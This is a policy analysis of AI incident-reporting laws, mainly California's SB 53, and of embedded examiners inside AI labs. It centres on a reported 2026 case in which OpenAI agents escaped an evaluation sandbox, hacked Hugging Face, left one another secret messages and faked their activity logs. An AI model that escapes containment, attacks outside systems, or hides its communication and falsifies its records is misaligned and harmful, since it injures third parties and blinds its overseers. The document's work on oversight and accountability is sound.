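The first serious test of California's law came within seven months, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Everything the public knew about the incident had come from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI had given access.

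The reason is the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which California, New York and Illinois share. Arnold and Llerena count four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

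KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and think it might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The law requires a report only if that condition is met, but an official would often need the facts in the report to decide whether it was.

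According to a California Assembly analysis, the reports are meant to ensure that officials track severe or high-risk events and respond promptly. For a foresight team, the definition's main weakness is its emphasis on actual harm. A government will hear about an accident that kills 50 people even if no company reports it, but it may never hear about a harmless escape that shows a new ability.

Europe may have done slightly better. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the hack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, though it is unclear whether the law required this or how much OpenAI disclosed. The EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident.

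### What investigators obtained

There is still little evidence about whether companies obey SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The filings are confidential, so some may have existed without her knowing. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

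The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more through an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of AI agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

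This is the best evidence so far that compulsion can reveal what voluntary disclosure leaves out, but the figures come from one side in a lawsuit. OpenAI may have counted incidents differently in public, left out trivial ones, or told other governments about incidents in private. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major developer had identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

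The information also came from an investigation rather than routine reporting. A subpoena works when officials already suspect something and know whom to ask, which in this case was more than two months after the hack, too late to help a scenario team in the spring. Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older and broader than SB 53. A government that wants to know about past incidents may therefore learn more through general investigative powers than through a narrow AI law.

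### New laws and the threat of preemption

California is already trying to widen its law. A report released on 18 November recommended more incident reporting and independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed that companies disclose more about their use of AI to automate AI research, a subject on which the British scenarios had some of their weakest evidence. The Legislature has not adopted these recommendations.

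Some developers favour stronger rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The company had just suffered for disclosing an incident voluntarily, so it had reason to want its rivals to have to disclose incidents too. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

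Federal policy is less settled. The White House's AI task force demanded incident reports from developers in October, then put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. The next day, three federal agencies published explicitly voluntary guidance on the same subject (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

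Congress could also override the state laws. In November 2025 a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a plan to do this through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The final bill left the plan out. A newer draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The draft would replace those laws with a federal framework, so its effect on what governments know would depend on that framework's reporting duties.

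### Objections to compulsion

Mulani and Whittlestone feared that mandatory or duplicate requests might reduce the amount and quality of what companies share, and wanted a single body to collect the reports. By January 2027, a large developer will have reporting duties in the EU, California and New York, with different deadlines. Its lawyers may well draft the shortest statement that satisfies all of them. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting California accept reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if one is adopted.

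Statutory reports contain less detail than the best voluntary ones. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents corrected the company's earlier explanation and described how often a model repeated the behaviour. Governments would know less if companies stopped publishing such accounts and filed only the minimum. There is no sign of this yet, since OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed accounts after SB 53 took effect. But the law did not cover most of those incidents, so companies have not really had to choose between filing the minimum and publishing a fuller account.

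Critics also fear that companies will treat reporting as a formality. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The events of 2026 support this criticism.

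Defenders of the law reply that it is a first step. Brookings values the regular updates, which can show a regulator how a company's account changes over time. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that acting early may entrench bad rules while waiting may be dangerous, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma for governments by producing evidence for later laws. They accept that California must get better at testing companies' claims. Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 could help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors.

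The economic argument that compulsory reporting discourages testing applies to one clause of SB 53. A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena recommend setting minimum standards for the assessments, so that skipping one would break the law. They also suggest reporting at fixed intervals, which would remove the incentive to rush tests before a release. Finally, they suggest letting companies combine or anonymise reports, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it.

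Companies may also fight disclosure in court. In December 2025 xAI challenged a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). That law requires publication, so the complaint has less force against confidential reports to officials, though these can still leak. A government can reduce that risk by asking for less, but a foresight team would then lose the plans and computing figures it most wants.

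Reporting thresholds based on computing power miss more models as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is California's threshold, an equally capable one would take fewer than 10²⁵, Europe's threshold, in about two years at the slower rate or about seven months at the faster one. Lawmakers can lower a threshold, but they would have to do so often, and each reduction would cover more companies with less dangerous models.

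Some dangers do not involve frontier developers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that such risks need independent incident reporting. A government can't require a report from a developer that doesn't know who is running its model, so it would have to rely on reports from victims and security researchers.

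Compulsory reporting is hardest to enforce against foreign developers. A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has duties under the EU AI Act, but the Commission cannot in practice enforce reporting on a model the company uses only in China. British planners depend even more on others, because most frontier developers are American. Voluntary requests have no more force abroad than laws do, which is a reason for governments to share reports with each other and to find evidence that does not come from companies.

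### Tests, chips and electricity

Government testing produces the most direct evidence. A law could make access to models more dependable than it is under the voluntary American framework of 2026, but it could not supply the people to test them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make testing by the US centre compulsory before release. Under the proposal, the centre could not block a model, and a developer could release it after a deadline even if the tests were unfinished. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as effective as the centre's staffing and tools.

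Governments can also estimate what companies can build by tracking AI hardware. Barnett observes that a few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Belfield adds that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, makes economic sense only for training a frontier model. Satellite images can often show signs of such a data centre, like on-site gas turbines.

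Officials could roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 1.5 kilowatts and can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. One gigawatt would run about 670,000 chips. Over 100 days they could perform at most 5.8 × 10²⁷ operations, or about 2.3 × 10²⁷ if the company achieved 40 per cent of the maximum. That is 23 times California's threshold, so officials could tell without asking the owner that the site was capable of a very large training run.

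Counting the chips at a site would not show what a training run there will produce. If Barnett's range for yearly progress in methods is right, a year later the same site could do what would take 3 to 60 times as much computation with today's methods. That twentyfold uncertainty is far larger than any error in counting chips. Hardware also shows little about internal deployment. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of only a few, and from outside it's hard to distinguish a data centre training a new model from one serving customers.

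Smuggled chips and military sites make the count less reliable in the countries where companies are least likely to answer questions. Barnett studied hardware tracking as a way to restrain AI development, and a few hidden clusters could make that fail. A foresight team can tolerate a larger error because it mainly needs to know whether the next generation of models will use twice or ten times as much computing power. It can probably estimate that from electricity use and chip sales.

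### Examiners inside the companies

People who work inside a company can see things that outsiders can't learn from its chips or published documents. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

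*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements OpenAI made in November with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to study how models work. Each has an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An earlier investigation shows the value of such access and the effect of a narrow scope. In August, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in the events leading to the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. No reporting law had brought out these facts, and outsiders learned a good deal from them about what a group of AI agents could do without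 supervision.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and its own investigation had worked. A company can limit what a report reveals, without censoring it, by deciding in advance which questions it will answer. Officials who read the new assessments should therefore look at the agreed scope before the findings.

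The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records, whereas METR has access by agreement. But METR can publish its findings, which makes them more useful to planners in other departments or countries than those of bank examiners, who normally keep theirs secret. Anthropic's right to redact will probably affect foresight teams more than safety regulators, because training methods and plans are what a company would most want to remove.

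The arrangements are also too new to have a track record. METR's presence in both companies could let it compare their models using the same methods, which no government relying on published documents can do. But it also makes much of what outsiders know about two leading developers depend on one non-profit organisation, and on its ability to keep both companies willing to give it access.

### If a company withdraws access

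A company might suddenly end an arrangement because of a quarrel over a report, a change of leadership or a secret it considers too valuable to expose. If METR's staff left Anthropic in March, a team writing scenarios in June would have findings at least three months old, which is about as long as METR's time-horizon measure of AI capability has recently taken to double.

People would at least notice the silence after examiners left a company, whereas they could miss a test result left out of a long report. Officials could treat that silence as a warning. A partial withdrawal would be harder to see. A company could keep its examiners but give them less time or fewer records, or not let them examine the newest model. Examiners could guard against this by publishing a list of the requests the company had refused, without describing the material.

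Governments can act in advance to limit the damage if a company withdraws access. A contract could require several months' notice and let examiners finish and publish work already under way. Officials could ask companies to let examiners brief foresight teams in confidence about material redacted from public reports. They could also keep using chip and energy estimates even while access is good, both as a fallback and to check the estimates against what the examiners saw.

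California may go further and make the access compulsory. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act on 7 December, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported the next day that state lawmakers want independent auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. A company could then no longer end the access at will, though it could still dispute what the auditors were entitled to see. Planners elsewhere would learn little unless the law let the auditors share their findings.
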